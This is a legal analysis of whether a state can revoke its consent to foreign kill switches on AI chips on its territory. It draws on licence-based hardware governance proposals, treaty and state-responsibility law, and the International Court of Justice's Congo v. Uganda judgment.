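# Revoking a state's consent to foreign control over infrastructure on its territory

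## Foreign kill switches and what it means to consent to them

A foreign kill switch is a mechanism that lets one state, or an international body, stop machines on another state's territory. Current discussion is mostly about AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed agreements under which states would accept such a switch on their data centres, so that each could be confident the others were keeping to agreed limits on dangerous AI development. In this section, the host state is the state where the chips are located, and the switch holder is whoever can stop them from outside.

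A treaty of this kind would give the switch holder standing consent, which is permission in advance for later acts, with no fresh request each time. Ad hoc consent covers one particular act when the occasion arises. A government is most likely to regret a kill switch just when someone is about to use it. No court has ruled on whether the host state can then revoke its consent to a kill switch, or whether the treaty's drafters can prevent it from doing so. Lawyers have to reason from the general law of treaties and from older arrangements over foreign troops, military bases, canals, dams and nuclear fuel.

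### How a remote shutdown would work

Engineers distrust the obvious design, in which the switch holder sends a signal that stops the chip. A host state that no longer consented could block the signal by unplugging a cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably get an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, add that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device, and so can block any message telling it to stop.

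Most current proposals therefore reverse the default, so that the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or routing data, and keeps a counter that starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, which goes to an authoriser, probably via the chip's owner. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence valid only for that number, so it cannot be reused. The block checks the signature and adds to its counter. Each operation then uses up one unit, and the block halts when the counter reaches zero.

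One block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down a law-abiding data centre.

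*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the same idea to treaty design. A national regulator or treaty body would issue licences limited by time or by quantity of computation, and could pause AI development by declining to renew them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a gentler scheme, proposed by the research organisation RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its computing performance.

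Another design puts the rules into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world and blocks computations that break a set of rules, such as training runs above a certain size. Nobody has to decide case by case. However, the processor might require a software update every three months or so and block the chip without one, which would give whoever signs the updates much the same power as a licensor. Petrie and colleagues also describe two features that bear on consent. Users could bind their own devices to a ruleset for a fixed period, during which even they could not undo it. A "baseline ruleset" could also keep some harmless kinds of computation permanently available, whatever the licensor does.

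Which side needs legal protection depends on the design of the switch. Under a command design, the host state has the physical advantage because it can cut the connection, so the switch holder needs a legal rule forbidding that. Under a licence design, the switch holder has the advantage. A host state that revokes its consent still owns chips that will stop within days without new licences, so it needs a rule obliging the switch holder to keep issuing them or to unlock the chips permanently.

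### Who would hold the switch

Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser open, mentioning domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues consider authorisers ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Each government's power to shut down a chip depends on the signature rule. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, the chip stops working only when all of them refuse. If every government must sign, any one of them can shut it down. A majority rule falls between the two.

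Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes kill switches in a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chips would need continuing signed certification from a counterparty, who would withhold it if a batch went astray. Large training runs could also require signatures from several parties, which Belfield compares to distributing a veto. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI computing. They would not expect anyone to use this ability often; its value would be the bargaining power it gave states that had fallen behind. Every host state would then also hold a switch, and a state that revokes its own consent can expect the others to revoke theirs.

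Aarne and Petrie argue that a major advantage of shared rulesets is that a participating state could not suddenly abandon the agreement, because it could not rewrite the rules on its own chips. It could still leave gradually if it could manufacture chips without the mechanism. This argument is about cryptography and does not establish the state's legal rights. A state might validly revoke its consent while the old rules still operate on its chips, or it might remain legally bound after its engineers have removed the mechanism.

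### What exists, and where governments and firms stand

None of these systems is in use under a treaty. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and rated hardware off-switches "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement got the same technical grade but was rated "speculative" politically, because many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage over them. Ansari rated control by several parties' signatures speculative outright, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. Some of the parts already exist. The H100 can verify its own firmware and attest to its state remotely, and Intel has sold processors with features that the buyer unlocks by licence.

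Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, though inspectors inside data centres could often verify compliance instead. Inspection can catch a violation, but it does not let a foreign state shut down a chip remotely.

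No treaty in force provides for a kill switch for AI chips. Drafts exist, including a 2025 model agreement on superintelligence with an article on withdrawal, but no state has signed one.

The idea has nonetheless caused diplomatic trouble. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches and argued publicly that nobody should build them.

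The dispute stemmed from a proposal in Washington by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist. He told Reuters of plans for a bill that would track exported chips and prevent them from booting if they lacked a proper export licence. The second measure would in effect have been a kill switch. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced in May 2025, centred on chips' location, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The draft discussed in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, included no mandatory kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

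The bill is now close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them, and periodic on-site audits would satisfy the requirement (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says that Nvidia's representatives privately took the opposite view (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker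 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia has meanwhile acted before the law requires it to. On November 30 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI computing, must run its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software infers the location of more than 100,000 processors from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

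Going from tracking a chip to disabling it is a bigger step politically than technically. Ansari mentions "region locking", in which a chip that cannot verify its location stops working. Such a chip depends on whoever runs the servers that answer its location checks, and Petrie and colleagues note that those servers could shut down a particular device by not responding to it. The American measures rest on export law and conditions of sale. They require nothing from the state where the chips end up, so that state has given no treaty consent under them that it could revoke.

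Talks between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have not covered foreign kill switches. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing President Trump over export controls while he was meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026. The reported results of that meeting and a second one in November are a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting incidents and an unspecified agreement on "joint guardrails".

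### The legal ideas involved

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, to the exclusion of other states. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that one state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Sending agents into a foreign data centre to switch it off would plainly fall under that ban. The law is less clear on switching it off remotely. The United Kingdom has said since 2018 that it sees no separate rule of sovereignty against cyber operations that fall short of unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. On that view, some shutdowns might not need consent, and revoking it would change little. Even then, shutting down a large part of a country's computing to coerce its government would be hard to defend, and a cautious switch holder would want consent.

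A treaty is a binding promise between states, or between states and international organisations. Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith. The treaty binds the state, so a change of government, whether by election or coup, does not cancel it. A state can bind itself this way and remain sovereign. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923 that the power to make such commitments is an attribute of sovereignty. Treaties can end, and parties can sometimes leave them. Leaving a whole treaty is called withdrawal, or denunciation, and differs from revoking consent to the kill switch while the rest of the treaty stays in force.

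Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks an obligation must stop the breach and repair the damage. Some circumstances preclude wrongfulness, meaning that they justify or excuse conduct that would otherwise be a breach. Valid consent is one of them under Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001.

A few rules of international law, called peremptory norms or *jus cogens*, bind states even if they agree otherwise. The standard examples are the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. This could matter a great deal for a kill switch if a remote shutdown counted as armed force, because a promise never to revoke consent to force might then conflict with a peremptory norm.

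### Three outcomes of revocation

"Can the host state revoke?" combines two questions. The first is whether the switch holder may still use the switch after revocation, and the second is whether the host state breaks an obligation by revoking. The answers can differ, so revocation has three possible outcomes.

Revoking consent may be both effective and lawful. A dinner guest has permission to be in the house, but the host can withdraw it at any time. The guest must then leave, and the host owes nothing. A treaty that let the host state withdraw its consent to a kill switch by written notice would work the same way. Once the notice took effect, the foreign state would need some other legal basis for a shutdown.

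Revocation may also take effect even though it breaks a promise. A homeowner who dismisses a builder halfway through a job has probably broken the contract and may have to pay for it, but the builder cannot insist on staying to finish the work. For chips, the switch holder would have a good claim against the host state but could no longer rely on the old consent to press the switch.

Alternatively, revocation may have no effect. A landowner who sells a neighbour a right of way across a field cannot cancel it unilaterally. The neighbour and the neighbour's successors may keep crossing, even after the field is sold. If consent to a kill switch worked the same way, the switch holder could lawfully shut down the chips over the host state's protest, and a host state that blocked the signal would be acting unlawfully.

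Domestic courts have not always agreed on whether a property owner can effectively revoke permission to stay after promising it and taking payment. In *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845), an English court held that a racegoer with a paid ticket had to leave when told to, whatever claim he might have under the contract. In *Hurst v Picture Theatres* (1914), the Court of Appeal held that a cinema had no right to eject a customer who had paid to see the whole film.

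The difference between those two results is most of what the parties to a kill switch agreement are bargaining over. Damages are a reasonable substitute for a lost evening at the cinema, but a poor one for a switch meant to stop a dangerous training run, because the run would be over long before a tribunal fixed the sum. If the host state can always revoke its consent effectively, even when doing so breaches the agreement, the consent protects the switch holder only for as long as the host state continues to agree.

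## Finding the source of the consent and checking that it is valid

A host state that wants to revoke its consent should first work out what it agreed to, and in what form. It could have consented to the same kill switch through a minister's letter, a public pledge, a treaty clause or a purchase contract, and some of these are harder to revoke than others. The state should also check that its consent was valid, because if it wasn't, there is nothing to revoke and the switch holder never had permission.

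Article 20 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility sets out the general rule. If a state gives "valid consent" to a given act by another state, the act is not wrongful in relation to the consenting state, provided that it stays "within the limits of that consent".

### What Article 20 covers

States routinely consent to conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. The International Law Commission (2007), in its commentary on the article, gives the examples of transit through airspace, official investigations and the location of facilities on a state's territory. A foreign licensing server inside a data centre would be such a facility. A switch operated entirely from abroad fits this example less closely, but the same principle should apply.

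The words "a given act" are hard to apply to standing consent, because nobody knows at signing which shutdowns will follow. But the Commission accepts advance consent, whether to a single situation or to a course of conduct. Standing consent can therefore work if it describes the conduct well enough, for instance by naming the chips, the triggers and the body that decides. An agreement to "any measures the authority considers necessary" would be a much weaker basis for shutting down half a country's computing.

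According to the International Law Commission, the state must also have actually expressed its consent. It is not enough that the state would have agreed if asked. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who proposed the first version of the article, rejected presumed consent in a 1979 report to the Commission because states would abuse it too often. A switch holder could not defend an unauthorised shutdown by arguing that the host state would surely have wanted to stop a dangerous training run.

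Ago did accept tacit consent, which a state gives through its conduct. In the *Russian Indemnity* case of 1912, Turkey had been paying off a war debt to Russia over more than 20 years. Russia had once demanded interest, but its embassy then accepted the instalments without reservation and treated the remaining balance as principal only. The tribunal held that Russia had given up the interest. Similarly, a government that repeatedly watches a foreign state stop chips on its territory, and never objects, might be taken to have consented to those shutdowns, though it would be a stretch to read its silence as permission for all future ones.

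Consent has to come before the act or while it is going on. If it comes later, it is a waiver, which means the host state gives up its claim but the act was still a breach when it happened. Ago's example is the landing of United States marines in Cuba in 1912, to which Cuba apparently agreed only afterwards. If the landing needed consent, the marines' presence became lawful only when Cuba agreed.

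Revoking consent does not seem to make acts already carried out under it unlawful. In the *Aunis* affair of 1863, the French consul in Genoa allowed Italian police to arrest five men on a French ship, then changed his mind the next day and asked for them back. Italy's foreign minister replied that the arrests were lawful because the police had waited for consent. That was one government's argument and not a ruling, but it is hard to see what else the police could have relied on. A host state that revokes its consent the day after a shutdown will struggle to show that the shutdown was unlawful when it began.

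The limits of the consent are often easier to argue about than its existence. The Commission notes that permission for commercial flights does not cover military transport, and that permission to station troops for a fixed period does not cover their staying longer. Likewise, permission to stop large training runs would not cover stopping a hospital's diagnostic system, and a five-year consent would expire even if no one revoked it.

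Not every condition limits the consent, though. The Commission says that a visiting force's failure to pay the agreed rent is wrongful but does not turn the force into an army of occupation. Similarly, a switch holder that missed an annual report might be in breach of a duty but still have consent to use the switch. A host state that wants missed reports to suspend its consent should write that into the text.

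Finally, a state's consent removes wrongfulness only in relation to that state. When Austria and Germany planned a customs union in 1931, Austria's consent could not release Germany from its duty to respect Austrian independence, because Germany also owed that duty to the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles. Data centres can raise the same problem. Estonia keeps copies of government data on servers in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable. If Luxembourg agreed to a kill switch for every data centre on its territory, the switch holder would probably still need Estonia's consent to stop those servers.

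A host state can also break a promise to a third state by consenting to foreign control. Ago gave the example of a state that lets in foreign troops after promising another state that it would not. The host has then wronged the state it made the promise to, although the troops have not wronged the host. The same would be true of a host state that had guaranteed a neighbour uninterrupted computing and then gave someone else the power to interrupt it.

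### Permission, or a changed obligation

The International Law Commission distinguishes between consenting to particular conduct and changing the underlying obligation. If a ministry gives a foreign regulator written permission to stop one named cluster of chips during a three-month safety trial, the foreign state still has a duty not to exercise power on the host state's territory. The permission sets that duty aside only for that cluster during the trial. If a treaty instead gives the regulator a 20-year right to stop any large cluster, the two states have changed what they owe each other, and the old duty does not return until the treaty right ends.

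The host state can probably revoke consent it gave by letter by writing another letter. To end a right granted by treaty, it needs a ground in the treaty itself or in the general law on ending treaties.

That conclusion about the letter is an inference, since Article 20 contains no rule on revocation. The nearest provision is Article 27 in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), under which a state must comply with its obligation again once the circumstance that excused its non-compliance no longer exists. So if the consent has ended, the switch holder must leave the chips alone. But Article 27 does not settle whether consent ends as soon as the host state declares that it has, or only if the host state had a right to end it.

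The drafting history helps to explain the gap. Ago thought that consent always produced an agreement between the two states, and that this agreement ended or suspended the obligation in that case. Even consent given in a simple letter would then be hard to revoke, because one party usually cannot undo an agreement alone.

Some of Ago's own examples support the opposite view. Syria and Lebanon told the Security Council in 1946 that French and British troops were on their territory against their will, and Ago read this as an attempt to show that they had given no consent that could justify the troops' staying. Egypt made the same complaint about British troops in 1947, but Britain could point to a 1936 treaty that allowed them to remain. The Council never decided which state was right. A dispute over a revoked kill switch would be similar, with one state objecting to foreign control and the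 other relying on an earlier agreement that allowed it.

The Swiss jurist Paul Guggenheim and others objected to Ago's scheme from the start. They argued that conduct a state has consented to breaches no obligation, so there is no wrongfulness for consent to remove. Ago answered that every excuse on the Commission's list worked this way, by lifting the obligation in the particular case.

James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who took over the project in its last years, sided with the critics. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), he argued that the rule on overflight forbids foreign aircraft to enter without consent, so a flight with consent complies with the rule and needs no excuse. Crawford thought that each rule should determine who could consent and how, and he recommended deleting the article.

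Giorgio Gaja, another Italian member, wanted to keep the article, but only for a narrow set of cases. He argued that when two states conclude an agreement on a military base, the agreement replaces the rule that would have prohibited the base, so no excuse is necessary. The article was for the remaining cases, in which a state exceptionally allows a specific activity, often by a unilateral act. James Kateka of Tanzania supported deletion for a more political reason: powerful states had too often used "prior consent" to justify intervention. The Commission kept the article. Tomka, in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, reported to the Commission in 2001 as chairman of its Drafting Committee that no government had opposed including it.

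If the kill switch is in a treaty, then on any of these theories the host state has to look to the treaty to see whether it can revoke its consent. The theories differ only when there is a bare permission. On Crawford's view, the test is whether the host state consents at the moment of the shutdown, so consent is easy to revoke. The final commentary seems closer to this view than to Ago's, because it describes a state's right to dispense with an obligation that another state owes it, and does not require an agreement. There is a separate dispute, with larger consequences, about whether consent to armed force is likewise part of the prohibition or a defence to breaching it.

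The distinction is open to criticism. Farhang's *The Notion of Consent in Part One of the Draft Articles* (2014) traces it to Ago's time as rapporteur, when the Commission came to hold that one kind of consent suspends obligations while another creates, changes or ends the rules behind them. The two kinds are easy to tell apart when the permission is for one arrest or one flight, but much harder when a government permits every shutdown of a certain type for 20 years, because a suspension that long and general is hardly different from a new rule. To decide which kind a state has given, a court would probably look at the form of the arrangement and the parties' intentions.

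### Sorting the arrangement into one of four sources

The adviser can begin by identifying the parties. If only companies have exchanged promises, the arrangement is a private contract and the host state has not consented to anything. Nvidia's requirement that some overseas cloud companies run its tracking software is an example. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil* case of 1952, the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was also an agreement between the two states. The court held that the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

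The International Law Commission confines Article 20 to the consent of states. Other rules sometimes give effect to a company's consent. For example, an investor that agrees to arbitration under the main convention on investment disputes suspends its home state's right to take up its case diplomatically. But a data-centre operator that accepts a remote off-switch can give up only its own objections, not the host state's. The host state could ban the switch by statute and leave the companies to resolve any contract dispute, subject to any trade or investment treaties that protect the seller.

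If the host state's government did make a promise, the adviser should check whether it made a treaty, whatever the document is called. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the Court held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement because they listed commitments the two states had accepted, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude one. A "memorandum" on chip security that contains firm duties, a date of entry into force and a procedure for disputes is likely to be a treaty too. If it is, the host state has to find an exit under treaty law.

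Even without a treaty, the state may have bound itself by a unilateral declaration. France did so in 1974, when its president and ministers announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Court held in the *Nuclear Tests* cases that these statements were binding, although no other state had promised anything in return. Under guiding principles that the International Law Commission drew up in 2006, a declaration binds only if it is clear and specific and comes from someone with authority to commit the state. If its scope is in doubt, it should be read narrowly.

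The tenth principle is that a state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. The Commission listed three things to consider: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Suppose a government announces at the United Nations that a foreign inspectorate may stop any of its large clusters until 2035, and a rival shuts down some of its own data centres in response. Revoking the declaration overnight would look arbitrary. If nobody had changed their behaviour, and the inspectorate had since come under a hostile state's control, the government would have a good case for revoking it.

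The wording of a declaration matters a great deal. "We permit the inspectorate to stop these clusters" may be no more than a permission, whereas "we will continue to permit it until 2035" is a promise. A declaration also cannot impose duties on other states without their acceptance. Under a licence design, for example, a host state could not oblige a foreign licensor to keep issuing licences simply by declaring that it must.

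Any remaining consent is informal permission, such as a ministry's letter, a political communiqué or a practice that officials have allowed to develop. The host state can normally end it by notifying the other side, although a sudden change might be unreasonable if the switch holder needs time to unlock the chips safely. Many arrangements would combine several sources. A state might sign a treaty on inspections, send a side letter about remote shutdown and leave the technical details to a contract between companies. The adviser should classify each promise separately, because the treaty does not automatically make the side letter binding.

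### Who can consent, and when a state can disown its consent

An official who can consent to one act cannot necessarily consent to another. The Commission contrasts a search of embassy premises with the establishment of a military base. Some older cases were lenient. In the *Savarkar* arbitration of 1911, a French gendarme had helped British police recapture an Indian revolutionary who had escaped ashore at Marseilles, and the tribunal treated his help as France's consent. A lasting power to switch off a country's computing is much more like a military base than an arrest, and a local police officer could not grant it.

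It is harder to tell whether a regional government can consent on the state's behalf. When Belgium sent troops to the Congo in 1960, it told the Security Council that the head of the provincial government had agreed. Other states questioned whether a province could consent to foreign troops. The Commission points out that a region's acts count as the state's when deciding who is responsible for a breach, but that this does not give the region power to consent. The same could easily be true of a province that hosts most of a country's data centres, or of a national AI regulator. For treaties, the Vienna Convention presumes that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent the state, but a technology minister generally needs written authority, known as full powers.

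A new government can rarely invalidate its predecessor's consent by arguing that parliament never approved it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Article 46 makes an exception only if the state broke an internal rule of fundamental importance about who may conclude treaties, and if the violation was "manifest", meaning objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith.

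In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), Nigeria argued that a 1975 declaration on the maritime boundary, signed by its head of state, was invalid because its constitution had required the approval of the Supreme Military Council. The International Court of Justice held that limits on a head of state's authority are not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised them, and that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional affairs. A host state would have a stronger case if its published constitution plainly required a parliamentary vote on foreign control of infrastructure and it was common knowledge that no vote had taken place.

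Error and fraud are more promising grounds for challenging consent to a kill switch, because the host state may not know what it is accepting. Suppose the agreement describes a mechanism that can stop only very large training runs, and engineers later discover that it can stop any chip. If the switch holder lied about this to get the agreement, Article 49 of the Vienna Convention lets the host state invoke fraud. If both sides were mistaken, Article 48 lets it invoke error, provided the mistaken fact was an essential basis of its consent. It cannot do so if it contributed to the error or had enough warning to discover it. A government that signed without examining the chip's documentation might therefore be unable to invoke error.

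A bad forecast does not count as an error of this kind, because the error must be about a fact. A state that consented because it expected foreign chips to remain the best on the market therefore cannot invoke error when it finds a better domestic supplier. A state can also lose its right to invoke error or fraud if it learns the truth and carries on as though the treaty were valid. The Convention has separate rules on bribing a state's representative and on coercing one through threats. These rules apply directly only to treaties, but the Commission says they give relevant guidance on other forms of consent.

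### Consent as the price of buying chips

The most likely complaint is that the government accepted the switch only because it could not buy advanced chips without one, and so had no free choice. The Commission requires consent to be "freely given", but under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, coercion of the state makes a treaty void only if it took the form of force, or a threat of force, that breaches the UN Charter's principles. Withholding chips is not force in this sense.

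States argued about this when they negotiated the Convention in 1968 and 1969. Nineteen states, most of them developing countries, proposed extending the article to economic and political pressure but did not press for a vote. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure, which has moral weight but does not make any treaty void. The British lawyer Ian Sinclair later defended the narrow rule, arguing that a wider one would put any treaty between a developing and a developed country at risk.

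Craven, in *The Ends of Consent*, is more critical of the narrow rule, arguing that it shifts attention from the quality of a state's consent to the lawfulness of the pressure, so that "coerced consent may still be consent". Economic domination is then overlooked, and consent becomes largely a matter of signing and ratifying correctly. This seems a fair description of the law and a fair reason to be uneasy about it, but it gives a host state little to argue before a tribunal. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the Court would not treat even an American trade embargo as unlawful intervention, and observed that a state need not continue trading with another unless it has undertaken to do so.

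A state must prove coercion even when it alleges military pressure. In the 1970s, Iceland claimed that it had accepted an agreement on fishing limits under pressure from the British navy. Craven notes that the International Court of Justice required clear evidence of coercion, beyond the presence of naval forces off the coast.

The answer could be different once a switch is in place. Its holder might threaten to shut down the host state's chips unless that state extends the arrangement for another ten years. If a remote shutdown is not a use of force, the threat is economic pressure and the extension stands. If a shutdown on that scale is a use of force, and nothing in the UN Charter justifies it, the extension is void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

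## What the World Court decided about withdrawn consent in Congo v. Uganda

The closest precedent on revoking consent concerns soldiers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo let Ugandan troops onto its territory, then fell out with Uganda and sued it. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether the troops had been there with Congo's consent, and when that consent ended. The court held that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time because this particular consent did not come from a treaty, which limits what can be inferred from the ruling.

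### From guests to invaders

In May 1997 Laurent-Désiré Kabila, a rebel leader backed by Uganda and Rwanda, overthrew the ruler of what was then Zaire. Armed groups hostile to Uganda's government were raiding Uganda from the east of the country, and Uganda said Kabila invited its army in to deal with them. Congo accepted before the Court that the troops had come with its government's consent. The government had authorised particular operations from September 1997, and as late as July 1998 it let Ugandan units move to a new position inside Congo.

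On 27 April 1998 Congo and Uganda signed a Protocol on Security along the Common Border. They agreed that their armies would "co-operate" to keep the border secure and peaceful, but the passages the Court quoted contain no express invitation for either army to enter the other country. Uganda then sent a third battalion, which brought its force to about 2,000 troops.

By the middle of 1998 Kabila wanted to reduce his former backers' influence. Rwanda worried him most because Rwandan officers held senior posts in the Congolese army, including chief of staff. On 28 July the government published a statement in which Kabila ended the Rwandan military presence. A brigade in the east rebelled on 2 August, and a coup attempt followed that night. Ugandan forces captured the town of Beni and its airfield on 7 and 8 August, while African leaders were meeting at Victoria Falls, where Congo accused Uganda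 and Rwanda of invading it. Over the next eleven months Ugandan troops moved deep into northern Congo.

Uganda claimed that it had Congo's consent until 11 September 1998, acted in self-defence from then until July 1999, and had consent again under a ceasefire agreement signed at Lusaka on 10 July 1999. Its last troops left in June 2003. The Court rejected the claim of self-defence and held that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force.

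### When the consent ended

Kabila's statement of 28 July named only the Rwandans. He thanked them for their help and added that their departure marked "the end of the presence of all foreign military forces". Congo argued that these words covered the Ugandans too, and that Kabila had not named them because there were so few. Uganda replied that Kabila was addressing the Rwandans alone. It also argued that Congo could not withdraw its consent without formally denouncing the April Protocol.

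The Court held that Congo needed "no particular formalities" to withdraw its consent. It found the wording of Kabila's July statement ambiguous and did not resolve the ambiguity, but held that Congo had withdrawn any earlier consent by 8 August at the latest, when the Victoria Falls summit closed. So an accusation made at the summit was enough to withdraw consent, and the judges did not ask whether Congo had given Uganda notice or time to leave.

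Kateka (2005), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, called the choice of 8 August rather arbitrary. He listed four other possible dates, from Kabila's statement in July to Uganda's decision of 11 September to invoke self-defence, and argued that Congo's leaders were only complaining about the situation. Uganda had appointed Kateka to the bench for this case, as a state may do when no judge has its nationality. He had earlier wanted the International Law Commission to delete its article on consent.

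This objection has some merit, because a state can accuse a foreign army of going too far without telling it to leave. But a government that accuses its neighbour of invasion can hardly still be inviting the same army to patrol the border. Kooijmans (2005), in *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, fully agreed with the majority that from the beginning of August Uganda could not rely on consent. The objection would be stronger in a dispute over chips. A host state might protest about one wrongful shutdown while still wanting the switch holder to watch its other data centres, so the protest alone would be weak evidence of revocation.

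The Court also relied on the limits of the consent, which it said was not "open-ended". Congo had let Uganda act against rebels near the border, and those limits on place and purpose would have applied even if the consent had lasted well beyond July. Although Beni and the two other towns that Uganda captured in August were close to the border, the troops had stopped chasing rebels and were seizing towns and airports. The Court found this so clearly outside the arrangement that it called the date on which consent ended "irrelevant" to these attacks.

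In the same way, a switch holder permitted to stop dangerous training runs would exceed that permission by shutting down the agreed chips in the agreed building to win a trade dispute. The host state would not need to show that it had revoked its consent. The Court's approach also makes the judgment a slightly weaker authority on revocation, because the judges could have condemned the August attacks without deciding when the consent ended.

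### A consent older than the treaty

Uganda's argument about denunciation raised the issue that matters most for a kill switch treaty, and the Court addressed it in paragraph 47. The judges accepted that it was reasonable to read the Protocol as continuing the authorisation for Ugandan troops in the border area, but held that the Protocol "was not the legal basis" for that authorisation. The Court reasoned that because Congo's consent "antedated the Protocol", Congo could withdraw it at any time without further formalities.

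The Court seems to have reasoned that Congo gave informal permission in 1997 and that the Protocol was later based on the assumption that this permission existed. Since the permission had never depended on the Protocol, Congo could end it without changing the Protocol.

The facts do not fit this fine distinction perfectly. One paragraph earlier in the judgment, the Court had said that Congo would permit the troops' continued presence "by virtue of the Protocol". Uganda told the Court that it had sent the third battalion "[p]ursuant to the Protocol", and Congo did not deny this. The judges did not explain how consent to that battalion could have come before the Protocol. Perhaps they thought that the 1997 permission covered the whole campaign against the rebels, however many battalions it took.

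In a written answer that the International Court of Justice has published, Uganda said that Congo had consented informally since May 1997 and formally through the Protocol. On that account, ending the informal consent would leave the formal consent in place. But Uganda was not entirely consistent. In a parallel human rights case, it said that Kabila had revoked the two governments' agreement in August 1998, according to the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human rights organisation.

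Paragraph 47 leaves open how a state may withdraw consent that it gave by treaty. The judges said that Congo could withdraw its consent freely because the consent did not come from the Protocol. A switch holder could read this as accepting Uganda's argument in principle, since it might suggest that consent which did come from a treaty would need formal denunciation. The "thus" that links the two points is deliberate, as the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) repeats it, but it does not settle the question. If someone may leave a club at any time because they never signed a membership contract, when members who did sign may leave still depends on their contract and on the general law.

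A host state could conclude the opposite, that an informal accusation was enough to override whatever the Protocol had contributed to the permission. As far as the judgment shows, nobody had denounced the Protocol by 8 August, yet the Court held that Congo had withdrawn "any earlier consent" by then. But the Court had already said that the Protocol was not the legal basis for the permission, so there was no treaty consent for the accusation to override.

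Lieblich, in *Intervention and Consent*, sides with the host state on the law, but mostly for reasons that do not come from the judgment. He writes that the Court required no formalities "absent any specific terms", but the judges did not state that qualification. He acknowledges in a footnote that they based the consent on informal agreements made before the Protocol. He then argues that a state can withdraw consent to armed force without following the formalities a treaty prescribes, relying on other scholars' arguments about the special status of the ban on force. The Institute of International Law, a private association of scholars, adopted a resolution on that subject in 2011.

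The most likely explanation is that the Court avoided the issue. If it had treated the Protocol as the source of the consent, it would have had to ask whether the Protocol contained an exit clause, whether the general law of treaties supplied one, and whether consent to foreign troops followed different rules, but it addressed none of these questions. Both sides in a dispute over a kill switch treaty could quote paragraph 47, but it should not decide the dispute.

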